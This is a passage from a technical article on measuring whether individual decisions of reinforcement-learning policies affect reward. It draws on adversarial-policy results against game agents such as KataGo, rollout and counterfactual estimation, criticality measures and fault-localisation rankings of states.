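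An unfamiliar opponent was not enough to confuse the runner, since opponents that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1% of the time in this contest. In a penalty shootout from the same set of games, such opponents won between 30% and 50% of the time, so a good part of the effect there may come from unfamiliarity alone.

Compared with lying limp, the contorted postures raise the blocker's win rate by more than 85 percentage points against the normal runner, but by at most 1 point against the masked runner, which cannot see the blocker. The blocker's policy is the same in both cases, but its opponent is part of its environment, so a decision's contribution to reward can vanish when the opponent changes. However, masking made the runner worse against a normal blocker, losing 78% of the time compared with 47% when it could see.

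The experiment tests the blocker's movement as a whole. Many of its individual twitches may add nothing to its reward, and finding out which ones would require replacing them separately.

Training the runner further against this blocker changed which blocking behaviour earned reward. The runner was now protected against the original blocker, but when the researchers repeated the attack, they found a new one that beat the runner by physically interfering with it.

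### Passing too early in Go

Wang, Gleave and colleagues used a similar method against KataGo in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023). Their first attacker played so badly that amateurs could beat it, yet it won more than 99% of its games against KataGo's network playing without search (looking ahead). The network would pass while it still had useful moves. The attacker, ahead on points, would then pass too, which ended the game.

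Whether the pass looks odd depends on which rules the observer has in mind. People usually agree at the end of a game to remove stones that cannot survive, and on that basis KataGo was far ahead and had good reason to pass. But the researchers used the computer-play rules KataGo had trained with, under which such stones still count, so an observer who knew this would see the pass as an inexplicable blunder.

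In a sample of 250 games, the network lost all 247 in which it passed and won the 3 in which it did not. The correlation is strong, but the network might have passed only in games it was going to lose anyway. Its own estimates don't help determine whether passing caused the losses, because after its last move it estimated its chance of winning at more than 99.5% in every game. On average, it predicted a win by about 135 points when it was one move away from losing by about 86.

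The researchers therefore forbade the network to pass until passing could no longer change the result. The same attacker then lost all 1,600 games, so the network had been losing nearly every game because it passed early instead of playing on. The rule otherwise had little effect on the network's strength, since the restricted version won 456 of 1,000 games against the original.

This establishes that passing caused the losses to this attacker, but the network had another weakness. A new attacker, trained against the restricted version, learned to capture large ring-shaped groups of stones. It won all 1,048 games against the network without search, and 95.7% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which KataGo plays well beyond human strength.

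*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three later defences: training on hand-made examples of the ring attack, nine rounds of alternating attack and defence, and a different type of network. New attackers beat all three too. One exposed another strange decision, in which KataGo gives away two stones. KataGo then needs to take one back, but the rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids it, even though the network's input marks the moves that this rule excludes. Giving the stones away would have gained nothing even without the rule. This attacker won 91% of its games against a version of KataGo playing at superhuman strength.

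### Giving away points in a won game

Go programs also make odd moves that barely affect their chance of winning. Go players know that AlphaGo often won by small margins and gave up points in the endgame. *SAI* (Morandin, Amato and colleagues, 2019) measured this in Leela Zero, an open-source program built on AlphaGo's design. On a 9 by 9 board, Leela Zero played 200 games against a weak opponent and won them all. The paper's own program, also called SAI, played the same opponent with a setting that made it seek a high score, and won 194 of 200 games.

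Two strong amateurs then judged 20 wins by each program without knowing which program had played them. They found no suboptimal moves by the winner in 18 of SAI's games and 11 of Leela Zero's. Leela Zero won by 6.3 points on average and SAI by 16.0.

Leela Zero's reward explains this. It counts only winning and losing, and a large lead makes moves that differ in points almost equal in win probability. Morandin and colleagues model the probability of winning as an S-shaped function of the expected lead $\ell$:

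$$P(\text{win}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta \ell}}$$

Here $\beta$ measures how certain the lead is. With $\beta = 1$, a player who is 10 points ahead and gives up 3 still has a 99.91% chance of winning, down from 99.995%. For a player who is 1 point ahead, the same mistake lowers the chance from 73% to 12%.

But some of these moves might also make a win safer. SAI lets us check this, because the same networks can play either for the win or for points. Against the weak opponent, playing for points as White raised the average winning margin from 7.5 to 16.6 and lowered the win rate only from 97.2% to 96.5%. When the networks played themselves, the same change lowered White's win rate from 69.2% to 57.3%. Since playing for points lowered the win rate much more against an equal opponent, we can't assume that every cautious-looking move does nothing to help win the game.

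A different reward changes which moves count as mistakes. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019) explains that KataGo's training and search also give weight to the size of the lead, partly to make the program more useful for analysing human games. Under that reward, a move that loses points has a negative contribution even when the win is safe. *Score vs. Winrate in Score-Based Games* (2022) describes a version of Leela Zero trained on the final score alone. It learned to play, but it stopped improving early and was weaker than a comparable program trained to win.

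### Why training leaves idle decisions in place

Training changes a policy in response to differences in reward. In states where every action has the same value, training does not favour any of them, so whatever the policy happens to do there can persist.

Behaviour that earns slightly less reward can also survive training, because noise in the returns hides the difference. On the lava floor, the triple left turn in the top row lowers the return by 0.018. Suppose that, early in training, the agent reaches the goal in 70% of episodes and otherwise earns nothing. The return then has a standard deviation of about 0.4, and the agent would have to try each way of turning about 1,000 times before the standard error of the difference fell to 0.018.

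Chance can also make a policy favour an action that has no effect at all. Policy-gradient methods, a common family of training algorithms, make actions more probable when high returns follow them. In the simplest version, each action taken in an episode moves the policy's parameters $\theta$ in proportion to $G\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$, where $G$ is the return. An action therefore shares the credit for everything that happened in the episode. If the choice of action in state $s$ has no effect on $G$, the average push is

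$$\mathbb{E}[G]\sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\,\frac{\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(a \mid s)}{\pi_\theta(a \mid s)} = \mathbb{E}[G]\,\nabla_\theta \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = 0$$

The last step holds because the probabilities always sum to 1, so their sum can't change.

This average is over infinitely many episodes, but training uses finite batches. Suppose the policy chooses between two pointless actions, A and B, with equal probability. In a batch of ten episodes, five succeed with a return of 1 and five fail with a return of 0, for reasons unrelated to that choice. Each success with A makes A more likely, each success with B makes A less likely by the same amount, and the failures have no effect. Five successes can't be divided equally between two actions, so this batch must push the policy toward either A or B. The chance that at least four of the five successes used the same action is 37.5%.

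These pushes add up like the steps of a random walk. Subtracting the average return from each episode's return, a standard way to reduce noise, halves the variance of the push in this example but doesn't remove it all. Once the policy chooses A 99% of the time, most batches contain few or no tries of B, so the habit can last a long time. Many training setups counteract this with a small bonus for keeping the probabilities spread out. But if the finished policy always takes its most probable action, it will choose A every time even if it prefers A by only 51% to 49%. The same arithmetic applies when a word in a language model's reasoning text has no effect on the answer.

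Other algorithms, such as DQN, estimate the value of each action and take the one with the highest estimate. Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, measured how often that action changes during training on Atari games. In a typical run, a single update changed it in about 10% of states. The researchers had asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates it would take to change the action in that many states, and the median guess was 1,000. Over a full run of ten million updates, the action changes about a million times per state on average.

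The changes continue after the policy has stopped improving. In Pong, where the final policy was arguably optimal, each update late in training still changed the action in about 5% of states. The researchers attribute this to noise in each update, which can affect every state because the same network parameters produce all the estimates. Performance can hold steady because many different policies earn the same return. In some states the action makes no difference, such as when a character is falling and can't steer, and often two routes lead to the same place.

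Schaul and colleagues checked which actions replaced which and found that most of these changes were not between actions known to be equivalent. Giving the agents redundant joystick actions hardly affected the rate of changes, but a training method that widens the gaps between action-values reduced it substantially, so near-ties seem to be part of the cause. The changes can also help during training by making the agent try different things.

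Policy-gradient methods have a similar problem. PPO, which is widely used, limits how far an update can move the policy in the states of the current batch. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) points out that the policy can still move beyond that limit in other states without anyone noticing.

The finished policy's choice among several near-equal actions may therefore depend on when training stopped. An easy first check on an odd-looking decision is to compare what several copies of the network, saved late in training, do in the same state. If the action keeps changing while the return stays level, the choice probably does not contribute to the reward. If the action stays the same, an intervention is still needed to test whether it contributes, because an accidental habit can be as stable as a useful one.

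## Estimating one decision's effect from repeated runs

For a real policy, anyone who can return to a state can estimate the action-values there by trying each action many times and running the policy after each try.

### From a saved state to the end of the episode

The procedure for one decision has five steps:

1. Restore the environment to the decision's state, along with the policy's memory if it has one.
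2. Make the agent take the policy's action, then let the policy run to the end of the episode. This is one rollout. Record the return from the restored state onward.
3. Repeat this until there are $n$ returns, using fresh random numbers each time.
4. Do the same with the comparison action. If the comparison is a random action, draw a new one for each rollout.
5. Average the returns for each action and subtract.

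$$\hat{C}(s,a) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} G_i(s,a) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} G_i(s,a')$$

Here $G_i(s,a)$ is the return of the $i$-th rollout that starts with action $a$ in state $s$, and $a'$ is the comparison action.

The policy's own action needs fresh rollouts too, even if a recorded episode already contains it. The recorded outcome is a single draw, and people often study an episode because it failed. Suppose two actions each succeed half the time. If we compared a recorded failure of the policy's action with the average of new rollouts for the alternative, the alternative would seem about 50 percentage points better.

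Zhang (2026), in *Credit Without Ground Truth*, therefore runs the original action again along with the alternatives. The agent is a language model with 7 billion parameters that does household tasks by typing commands in ALFWorld, a text game. Zhang took four decisions from each of 43 recorded episodes, 172 in all, and at each one ran 16 rollouts for the original action and 16 for each of four alternatives. Zhang then repeated all of this with new random numbers to see whether the estimates would match, which brought the total to 27,520 rollouts.

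### Getting back to the state

The procedure needs either a simulator that can save and restore its state or a log that can be replayed. Repeating the logged actions from the start of the episode leads back to the same state if the environment is deterministic or its random numbers were recorded. *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures* (2026) does this with agents that write and run code, rebuilding the first part of a session and resuming it several times. When the agent takes the same next action every time, the resumed runs contain no alternative to compare it with, so the paper inserts a different action, executes it, and lets the agent continue from the real output.

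A replay can look right without restoring everything. *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) examines this in AppWorld, a test environment in which agents operate simulated apps. A replay may have to reproduce the printed output, the database changes, the verdict of the program that checks the task, or the state that a later program will need. Two ways of rebuilding failed sessions differed a lot in how often they passed a strict text comparison, but most of this difference disappeared when the comparison used the final database and the checker's verdict instead. For rollouts, the state that later steps need matters most, because the policy has to continue from it.

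Without a simulator or a replayable log, one can wait for the policy to reach the state and, each time it does, toss a coin to choose between the policy's action and the comparison action. This is an ordinary randomized experiment, but it is slow for rare states and unacceptable if the comparison action might hurt someone.

The other option is to learn a model of the environment from records and run the rollouts in the model. Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, show how this can go wrong. They simulated the treatment of 1,000 intensive-care patients with sepsis and removed the patients' glucose levels and diabetes status from the records. They fitted a model to the remaining data and used that model to train a new treatment policy. The new policy scored higher in the model than the policy that had produced the records,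 but it did much worse in the original simulator.

To find out why, they looked at patients who had died but who, according to the model, would probably have lived under the new policy. These made up 10% of the records. In one such case, the new policy would have stopped treatment while the patient's glucose was dangerously low. In the records, patients whose other vital signs were normal usually went home once treatment stopped, so the model predicted a quick discharge. Rollouts in this model would give the decision to stop treatment a large positive contribution, and running more of them would make that estimate more precise without correcting it.

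### How many rollouts it takes

When a task ends in success or failure, a standard formula gives the number of rollouts needed for each action:

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two success rates. The constant 1.96 sets a 5% chance of reporting a difference when the rates are equal, and 0.84 sets an 80% chance of detecting the difference when it is real.

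In state B, the ordinary step beside lava, the policy's action succeeds 90% of the time and a random action 30% of the time. The formula gives about 7 rollouts per action, but it is rough for such small numbers, and an exact test would need about 12. In state A, the odd-looking turn, the rates are 90% and 89%, and the formula gives about 14,700 rollouts per action.

So the decisions that observers are most likely to ask about can take the most rollouts to test. The number of rollouts needed grows with the inverse square of the difference, so an effect half as large takes four times as many. If all 600 decisions in one of the shortened Atari games were like state A, testing them would take nearly 18 million rollouts. Even if none of the 600 mattered, about 30 would appear to, because each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm.

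A decision may still affect reward even if a test finds no difference. To show that the effect is too small to matter, one has to choose a margin and run enough rollouts for the whole uncertainty interval to fit inside it. If both actions succeed about 90% of the time and the observed difference is exactly zero, a 95% interval fits within ±0.05 after about 280 rollouts per action, within ±0.01 after 6,900, and within ±0.001 after 690,000. The interval never narrows to zero, so sampling cannot show that there is no effect. Exact answers are available only in special cases. In a deterministic environment with a deterministic policy, as on the lava floor, one rollout per action gives the exact difference. If two actions always give the same reward and lead to the same next state, the difference is zero and no rollouts are needed.

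With 16 rollouts per action, Zhang's uncertainty intervals excluded zero for only 3 of the 172 decisions, and the median interval was 0.59 wide on a scale where success counts as 1. An estimate of zero at this sample size is therefore very weak evidence that a decision has no effect.

In the repeat run, the correlation between the two sets of estimates was 0.74, compared with 0.24 when the first set had only one rollout per action. But the correlation between the two rankings was only 0.33. A likely reason is that a few large effects appeared both times while many small ones changed order. The order was more consistent within an episode, where 103 of the 150 pairs of decisions with no tie in either set were in the same order both times. Another 108 pairs were tied in at least one set.

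Using two sets of runs also helps avoid overrating the best alternative. Zhang chose the alternative using the first set and measured it using the second. In 30 failed episodes, at the decisions where the agent had been least confident, the chosen alternatives succeeded 8.5 percentage points more often than a rerun of the original action.

Prior knowledge can also reduce the number of rollouts. In *Retrospective In-Context Learning for Temporal Credit Assignment with Large Language Models* (2026), one language model reads what happened after an action and writes advice for the state in which it was taken. The policy, a second language model, then reads the advice, and the resulting change in each action's probability is used to estimate that action's advantage. In a corridor with a key at one end and a door at the other, this took about a hundredth as many samples as averaging returns. But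 language models are trained on plenty of text about keys and doors, so the reduction may be much smaller in a task that such text rarely covers.

### Whether the decision mattered this time

Rollouts give an estimate of a decision's average effect and bounds on the probability that a single successful episode would have failed without that decision.

In state A, the policy's action succeeds 90% of the time and one of the alternatives 88% of the time. If the alternative fails whenever the policy's action does, and in another 2% of cases, only 2.2% of the policy's successes would have been failures with the alternative. If the two actions never fail under the same circumstances, the share is 13.3%. Separate rollouts of the two actions can't show where in this range the true share lies. In state B, where each alternative succeeds 10% of the time, the share is at least 89%, so a reviewer can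 be fairly confident that the episode succeeded because of the step beside the lava.

A smaller range requires a description of the luck itself. A structural causal model provides one by writing each new state as a fixed function of the old state, the action and a noise term:

$$s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t, u_t)$$

All of the environment's randomness is in the noise terms $u_t$, so the environment is deterministic once they are known. To find out what would have happened in a recorded episode under a different action, one infers which noise could have produced the episode, changes the action, and reruns the episode with the same noise.

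In a simulator, this can be as simple as saving the random numbers and reusing them, but each number must serve the same purpose in both runs. If the new action makes the simulator draw one extra number, all the later ones shift by one place and the two runs no longer have the same luck.

Outside a simulator, people usually know at most how likely each next state is, and this is not enough. Oberst and Sontag give an example with four possible next states:

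| Next state | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability after the action taken | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Probability after the alternative | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

Suppose the environment draws a number between 0 and 1, and the states divide up that range in the order 1, 2, 3, 4. The action taken led to state 2, so the number was between 0.25 and 0.5. Under the alternative action, the same number would have led to state 3. If the order were 1, 2, 4, 3, that number would have led to state 4 instead. Both orders produce exactly the probabilities in the table, so no experiment can distinguish them.

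The first answer is also odd, because the alternative makes state 3 less likely and leaves state 2 as likely as before. Oberst and Sontag rule out such answers with a condition they call counterfactual stability. When state $i$ occurred, the alternative could have led to state $j$ instead only if it multiplies the probability of $j$ by a larger factor than that of $i$. Under this condition, the outcome here could have stayed state 2 or become state 4.

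They then give a mechanism that satisfies the condition, the Gumbel-max model. Each possible next state $j$ gets its own random bonus $g_j$, and the state with the highest total occurs:

$$s_{t+1} = \arg\max_j \big[\log p_j + g_j\big], \qquad g_j = -\log(-\log u_j)$$

The $u_j$ are independent random numbers between 0 and 1. With bonuses of this form, each state $j$ occurs with probability exactly $p_j$. To estimate what would have happened under the alternative, we draw sets of bonuses, keep those that reproduce the observed state, replace the old probabilities with the new ones, and check which state now has the highest total. In the example, state 2 would have occurred again with probability 77% and state 4 with probability 23%.

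These percentages assume counterfactual stability, which no data can test because a mechanism that violates it can fit every observation and experiment equally well. A claim that a decision saved one episode may therefore depend partly on which mechanism was chosen, unless the simulator's own random numbers are available or the average effect is as large as in state B.

### Giving both actions the same luck

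Running both actions with the same noise helps even when only the average effect matters, because much of the noise cancels when one result is subtracted from the other. In the best case for state A, the random action fails whenever the policy's action does, and in another 1% of runs. About 780 pairs of rollouts would then be enough, instead of 14,700 rollouts per action. *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures* credits shared noise with making a small number of replays usable.

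*Look Back* (Kim, Abbasov and colleagues, 2026) uses the same idea to train policies. The method takes a real run and generates alternative runs in which the policy chooses again but the environment's noise is the same. The baseline for each run is the average return of the others. An action that earned a high return under favorable noise therefore gets little credit if the alternatives also did well under that noise.

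One of their test problems shows how much sharing noise can help. The agent sees a number $c$ and picks a number $a$, and the environment adds noise $u$ with standard deviation $\sigma$. The reward is $\sigma^2 - (c - a - u)^2$, so picking $a = c$ is best. On average, that choice earns 1 point more than one that is too low by 1. With separate noise and $\sigma = 10$, the difference between the two rewards has a variance of 40,400. If both choices face the same noise, the difference is $1 - 2u$, which has a variance of 400, so about a hundredth as many pairs give the same precision. In the experiments, the standard methods got much worse as the noise increased, while the method with shared noise kept learning quickly and stably.

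Sharing noise does not always help. Kim and colleagues separate the luck that affects all actions alike from the luck that changes how the actions compare. They prove that, with four runs per group, sharing reduces the variance if the standard deviation of the first kind is at least about 3.8 times that of the second. Sharing may cancel little noise in a task where chance mostly decides which action is right.

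Repeated runs also avoid having to choose a mechanism, because they estimate only the average effect. Any structural model that reproduces the environment's probabilities gives the correct average effect, and the choice among such models affects only how noisy the estimate is.

This makes the method usable without a simulator that can be reset. For the dinosaur game in the Chrome browser, Kim and colleagues trained a video-generating model on ordinary recordings of play. They ran the model backwards to find the noise behind a recorded frame, then forwards from that noise with a different action. The obstacles stayed much closer to those in the recording than when the model generated the future from new noise. Policies trained on futures that reused the recovered noise hit 3.8% of obstacles on average over 15 training runs, compared with 7.9% for policies trained on futures generated from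 new noise. The 7.9% average has a standard deviation of 14 percentage points, so a few failed training runs probably account for much of the gap.

### Effects that fade before the episode ends

An early decision can change the next state a great deal and still be hard to detect in the final outcome. Suppose the agent is in either a good or a bad position and succeeds if it ends in the good one. The position has a 10% chance of switching at every step. A decision that determines the current position changes the probability of success by 10.7 percentage points if ten steps remain, but by only 1.2 points if twenty remain. Detecting the effect takes about 340 rollouts per action in the first case and about 29,500 in the second.

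Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, proves a general limit of this kind. It measures how different two probability distributions are by the chi-squared divergence:

$$\chi^2(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x \frac{(P(x) - Q(x))^2}{Q(x)}$$

Let $\Delta^2$ be the divergence between the states that two versions of a step lead to, and let $d$ be the number of steps left. If at most a fraction $\eta$ of the divergence survives each later step, at most $\eta^d \Delta^2$ is left in the outcome. Telling the two versions apart from outcomes alone then takes at least

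$$n \geq \frac{(1-\varepsilon)^2}{\eta^d \Delta^2}$$

samples, where $\varepsilon$ is the sum of the two error probabilities one is willing to accept. Solving for $d$ gives the greatest distance at which $n$ samples could be enough, the critical horizon:

$$d_{\text{crit}} = \frac{\ln\big(n\Delta^2/(1-\varepsilon)^2\big)}{\ln(1/\eta)}$$

With the switching positions, $\eta$ is 0.64. The horizon grows only with the logarithm of the number of samples, so doubling the samples extends it by about one and a half steps.

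The limit requires $\eta$ to be below 1, meaning that every later step must blur the difference between the two versions. It also assumes that the later steps work the same way in both versions, that the samples are independent, and that the only observation is success or failure at the end. Many decisions in games and gridworlds do not meet the first condition. On the deterministic lava floor, no step blurs the difference, and the effect of a Sokoban push that locks the level lasts until the end however many steps are left. Pairs of rollouts with shared luck are not independent, so they can do better than the limit. If the switches come from outside events that put both runs in the same position, about 670 pairs are enough at twenty steps.

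Emadi tested the formula in simulated chains of 40 steps, with 1,000 samples for each version. For $\eta = 0.7$, the predicted limit was about 26 steps. A simple classifier identified the right version 89% of the time at a distance of one step and did no better than chance from about 23 steps onward. For $\eta = 0.8$, the predicted limit was about 41 steps, longer than the chain, so this case did not test where the limit lies. Accuracy fell with distance but stayed above chance throughout, as predicted.

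More rollouts from the same starting point may also add less information than the same number of independent ones. Emadi shows that $W$ rollouts whose outcomes have a correlation of $\rho$ with one another are equivalent to only $W/(1 + (W-1)\rho)$ independent rollouts. When a language model answered the same school maths problem 16 times, the answers were equivalent to about 2.2 independent samples. For conclusions about a type of decision across many episodes, it is therefore better to sample more episodes than to run more rollouts from each. For one decision in one saved state, rollouts with fresh random numbers are independent, so this correction isn't needed.

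Taking an intermediate measurement is often the most efficient way to deal with the fading of a decision's effect. With $\eta = 0.7$, measuring ten steps after the decision instead of twenty lowers the minimum number of samples by a factor of 35. But this approach estimates only the decision's effect on the intermediate measurement, and someone still has to show that this measurement matters for the reward.

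### Resampling the action in one state

To find out which states are worth all these rollouts, one can ask how much the return varies when only the action there changes. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CARL*, call this a state's criticality:

$$C_\pi(s) = \operatorname{std}_{a' \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s)}\big[R(\tau_{s,a'})\big]$$

One way to estimate the effect of a decision in state $s$ is to draw several actions from the policy in that state, follow each one to the end of the episode, and take the standard deviation of the final rewards. After the first action, the policy always takes its most likely action, so the variation doesn't include randomness from the policy's later choices.

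The policy is a language model that answers factual questions by using a search engine and reading web pages. Shen and colleagues measured 294 states from 70 questions. In more than half, changing the action had almost no effect on the reward. In about 10%, the standard deviation was above 0.4. For a reward of 0 or 1, that would mean between 20% and 80% of the resampled actions led to success. Choosing search terms or a page to open mattered more than summarising text or writing the answer, and the first few states tended to matter more than later ones. Early effects were probably easier to see here than the critical horizon would suggest, because the policy's later choices were not random.

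CARL applies this finding to training. Measuring the criticality of every action would take too much computation, so CARL uses the policy's uncertainty about its next action instead and updates the policy only on actions from uncertain states. With a 4-billion-parameter model and up to 32 actions per question, an automated judge accepted 61.9% of the answers after training with CARL and 59.7% after training with GRPO, a common method that gives every action in an episode the same credit. CARL updated the policy on 72% fewer actions, though it generated more of them. In a version limited to 10 actions, adding the low-uncertainty actions back into the updates lowered accuracy from 60.5% to 59.4%. Leaving out most decisions therefore did not lower accuracy, which fits the finding that many of them are idle, although CARL chose actions by uncertainty rather than measured criticality.

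Criticality measures how much the choice of action matters in a state, not whether the chosen action was good. If half of the sampled actions succeed and half fail, criticality is 0.5 whether the agent picked one that succeeds or one that fails. It also covers only the actions that the policy is likely to take, so a deterministic policy has zero criticality everywhere, even beside the lava. Shen and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness in their stand-in for criticality, which misses states where the policy is confident and wrong.

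If later steps stay random, a high variation in reward can be misleading. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Critical-State RL*, found a case in which a language model gave the same kind of response in every run, a plain refusal that used no tools. The reward still jumped between 0 and 1, with a standard deviation of 0.48, because of what happened afterwards. They split the variance into two parts:

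$$\operatorname{Var}(R \mid s) = \operatorname{Var}_a\big(\mathbb{E}[R \mid s,a]\big) + \mathbb{E}_a\big[\operatorname{Var}(R \mid s,a)\big]$$

Runs from the same state earn different rewards, partly because of the choice of action and partly because of later luck. To separate the two, the method samples several actions in that state and continues the run several times after each one. The average rewards for different actions would differ somewhat even if the actions were equally good, so the method subtracts the variation that luck alone would produce.

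They tested whether this identifies the responses worth training. In one task, a tool the model needs becomes available one turn after the user's request. The variance due to the action was 0.027 for the response after the tool arrives and 0.010 for the one before. Training the later response raised the success rate from 14% to 28%, while training the earlier one lowered it to 9.5%. In another task, the user at first leaves out a necessary detail. The variance was 0.036 for the response before the detail arrives and zero for the one after. Training the earlier response raised the success rate from 43.5% to 47.3%, while training the later one raised it to 44.5%. In both tasks, the response with the higher variance was the better one to train. The size of the variance did not predict how much training would help, since training the response with the largest variance raised the success rate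 by less than 4 percentage points.

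## Ranking a policy's decisions by software fault localisation

Testing decisions one at a time takes a separate batch of runs for each decision. Pouget and colleagues instead score all the states from a single set of runs. They replace the policy's action in many states at once, record which runs go badly, and rank the states with formulas that programmers use to find bugs.

### How programmers rank lines of code

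Spectrum-based fault localisation ranks the lines of a program by how strongly each is associated with failure. The programmer runs a set of tests and records which lines each test executed and whether it passed. A line is more suspicious if it runs more often in failing tests than in passing ones. The programmer then reads the lines in order, starting with the most suspicious.

The short function below should return a number without its sign, but line 2 contains a bug.

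```
1   if x < 0:
2       return x      # should be -x
3   return x
```

Suppose four tests call it with −3, −5, 2 and 7. The first two fail. Line 1 runs in all four tests, line 2 only in the failing ones, and line 3 only in the passing ones.

For each line, the method needs four counts. $a_{ef}$ is the number of failing tests that executed the line, and $a_{nf}$ is the number of failing tests that did not. $a_{ep}$ and $a_{np}$ are the same counts for passing tests. Two popular formulas turn them into a score:

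$$\text{Ochiai} = \frac{a_{ef}}{\sqrt{(a_{ef}+a_{nf})(a_{ef}+a_{ep})}}$$

$$\text{Tarantula} = \frac{\dfrac{a_{ef}}{a_{ef}+a_{nf}}}{\dfrac{a_{ef}}{a_{ef}+a_{nf}}+\dfrac{a_{ep}}{a_{ep}+a_{np}}}$$

Ochiai is the geometric mean of the share of failing tests that ran the line and the share of tests running the line that failed. Tarantula compares the share of failing tests that ran the line with the share of passing tests that did. Both formulas give line 2 a score of 1 and line 3 a score of 0. Line 1 gets 0.71 from Ochiai and 0.5 from Tarantula. FauxPy, a tool for Python programs, prints a ranking for each of these formulas and for a third, DStar.

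The scores only reflect which lines and failures occur together. If a program prints an error message whenever something goes wrong, the line that prints it will run in every failing test and no passing one, so it will also score 1. A second family of methods involves changing the code and checking how the test results change. *A Theoretical Framework for Understanding Mutation-Based Testing Methods* (2016) describes using such a change either as a possible fix or as an artificial fault whose effects may resemble those of the real one.

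### From lines of code to decisions

Three of the four researchers behind the policy ranking had already used these formulas on image classifiers. In *Explaining Image Classifiers using Statistical Fault Localization*, Sun, Chockler and colleagues (2019) masked random sets of pixels, recorded whether the network still gave the image the same label, and used the results to rank the pixels. The policy version uses the comparison action in place of the mask.

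The user chooses how many runs to make, what counts as a pass, the comparison action, a state abstraction, and a mutation rate $\mu$, the probability of replacing the policy's action in a state. The ranking then takes six steps:

1. Start an episode. The first time the agent reaches a state, toss a coin that comes up "replace" with probability $\mu$.
2. If it does, take the comparison action. Otherwise, take the policy's own action.
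3. If the agent returns to that state during the same run, do the same thing again without a new toss.
4. At the end of the episode, mark the run as a pass or a fail. Repeat from step 1 until there are enough runs.
5. For each state, take only the runs that reached it. Count how many passed and failed with the policy's action, and how many passed and failed with the comparison action.
6. Turn the four counts into a score and sort the states by it. States that no run reached get the lowest score.

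With $n$ states, there are $2^n$ possible sets of states in which to replace the policy's decision, far too many to try them all. Tossing the coin only when the agent reaches a state samples these sets at random, without spending replacements on states that the run never reaches. The replacements also lead the agent to states that the policy normally avoids, so the ranking includes some of those too.

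Each run gives evidence about every state it passes through. Pouget and colleagues list 5,000 runs each for MiniGrid and CartPole and 1,000 for each Atari game. Computing one ranking took 10 to 36 minutes.

### What counts as a pass

The formulas require each run to be labelled a pass or a fail, and they work best with a balance of both. In CartPole, a run passed if the pole stayed up for all 200 steps. In MiniGrid, it passed with a reward of at least 0.8, which means reaching the goal within about 71 of the 322 steps. For other tasks, Pouget and colleagues passed runs whose reward exceeded a threshold, which they lowered if too many runs failed. They set the mutation rate by hand, to 0.2 in most environments and 0.4 in CartPole. Sun and colleagues had automated the equivalent choice for images by masking fewer pixels after each changed label and more after each unchanged one.

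A low pass mark can make decisions that matter only later in a game look unimportant, because once a run has enough reward to pass, nothing that happens afterwards affects whether it passes. The Atari pass marks are often very low. In Qbert, for example, a run needs 75 points, while the trained policy averages 7,620.

For 14 of the 23 Atari games in the results, the listed condition for success is a reward of at least 0. Breakout scores can't be negative, so every run would meet that condition and there would be no failures to count. The description of the method uses "more than" instead of "at least", so a Breakout run probably had to score at least one point. The trained policy averages 19.6 points in Breakout. A ranking based on this condition shows which decisions help the agent score at all, and these may differ from the ones that take it from 10 points to 20.

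### Grouping similar states

An exact state may occur in only one or two runs, which is too few to score it, so the ranking often needs a state abstraction. For the Atari games, Pouget and colleagues convert the screen to greyscale, shrink it to 18 by 14 pixels and round each pixel's brightness to a whole number from 0 to 8. In MiniGrid they use the agent's view unchanged.

A CartPole state consists of four numbers: the cart's position and speed, and the pole's angle and speed. The abstraction rounds each number and drops its sign so that mirror images count as one state. But a mirror image reverses all the signs together, so dropping each sign separately also merges states that are not mirror images. For example, it groups a pole that leans right and is falling further right with one that leans right and is swinging back up. The first state is much more urgent, but both get the same score.

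### One state worked through

Suppose 100 runs reach a state. The coin selects the comparison action in 40 of them and leaves the policy's action in place in the other 60:

| | Failed | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison action (40 runs) | 32 | 8 |
| Policy's own action (60 runs) | 18 | 42 |

Let the replacement be the suspect, in the role of the executed line of code. Then $a_{ef}=32$, $a_{nf}=18$, $a_{ep}=8$ and $a_{np}=42$:

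$$\text{Ochiai} = \frac{32}{\sqrt{50 \times 40}} = 0.72 \qquad \text{Tarantula} = \frac{0.64}{0.64+0.16} = 0.80$$

In an idle state, runs fail equally often with either action. If 20 of the 40 runs with the comparison action fail and 30 of the 60 others do, Ochiai gives 0.45 and Tarantula 0.50. The first state therefore correctly ranks above the idle one.

The published definitions give the opposite result. Pouget and colleagues use $e$ for runs that kept the policy's action and $n$ for runs that replaced it. Putting these counts into the printed formulas gives the first state scores of 0.33 and 0.30, and the idle one 0.55 and 0.50. Sun and colleagues assign the letters the same way in the image paper, and admit to "slightly abusing the notions of passing and failing tests".

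One fix is to treat the replacement as the suspect, as above. The other is to keep the printed meaning of $e$ but look for the causes of success, by exchanging pass and fail. The first state then scores 0.77 and 0.70, again above the idle state's 0.55 and 0.50. A program that followed the printed definitions would put the most important states at the bottom, and its pruned policies should do worse than random ones. The reported rankings did much better than random, so the program that produced them almost certainly uses the equivalent of one of these fixes. Anyone who rebuilds the method from the paper should first check that it ranks an obviously important state near the top.

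### How the formulas differ

Pouget and colleagues also use two other formulas, Wong-II and Zoltar:

$$\text{Wong-II} = a_{ef}-a_{ep} \qquad \text{Zoltar} = \frac{a_{ef}}{a_{ef}+a_{nf}+a_{ep}+\dfrac{10000\,a_{nf}\,a_{ep}}{a_{ef}}}$$

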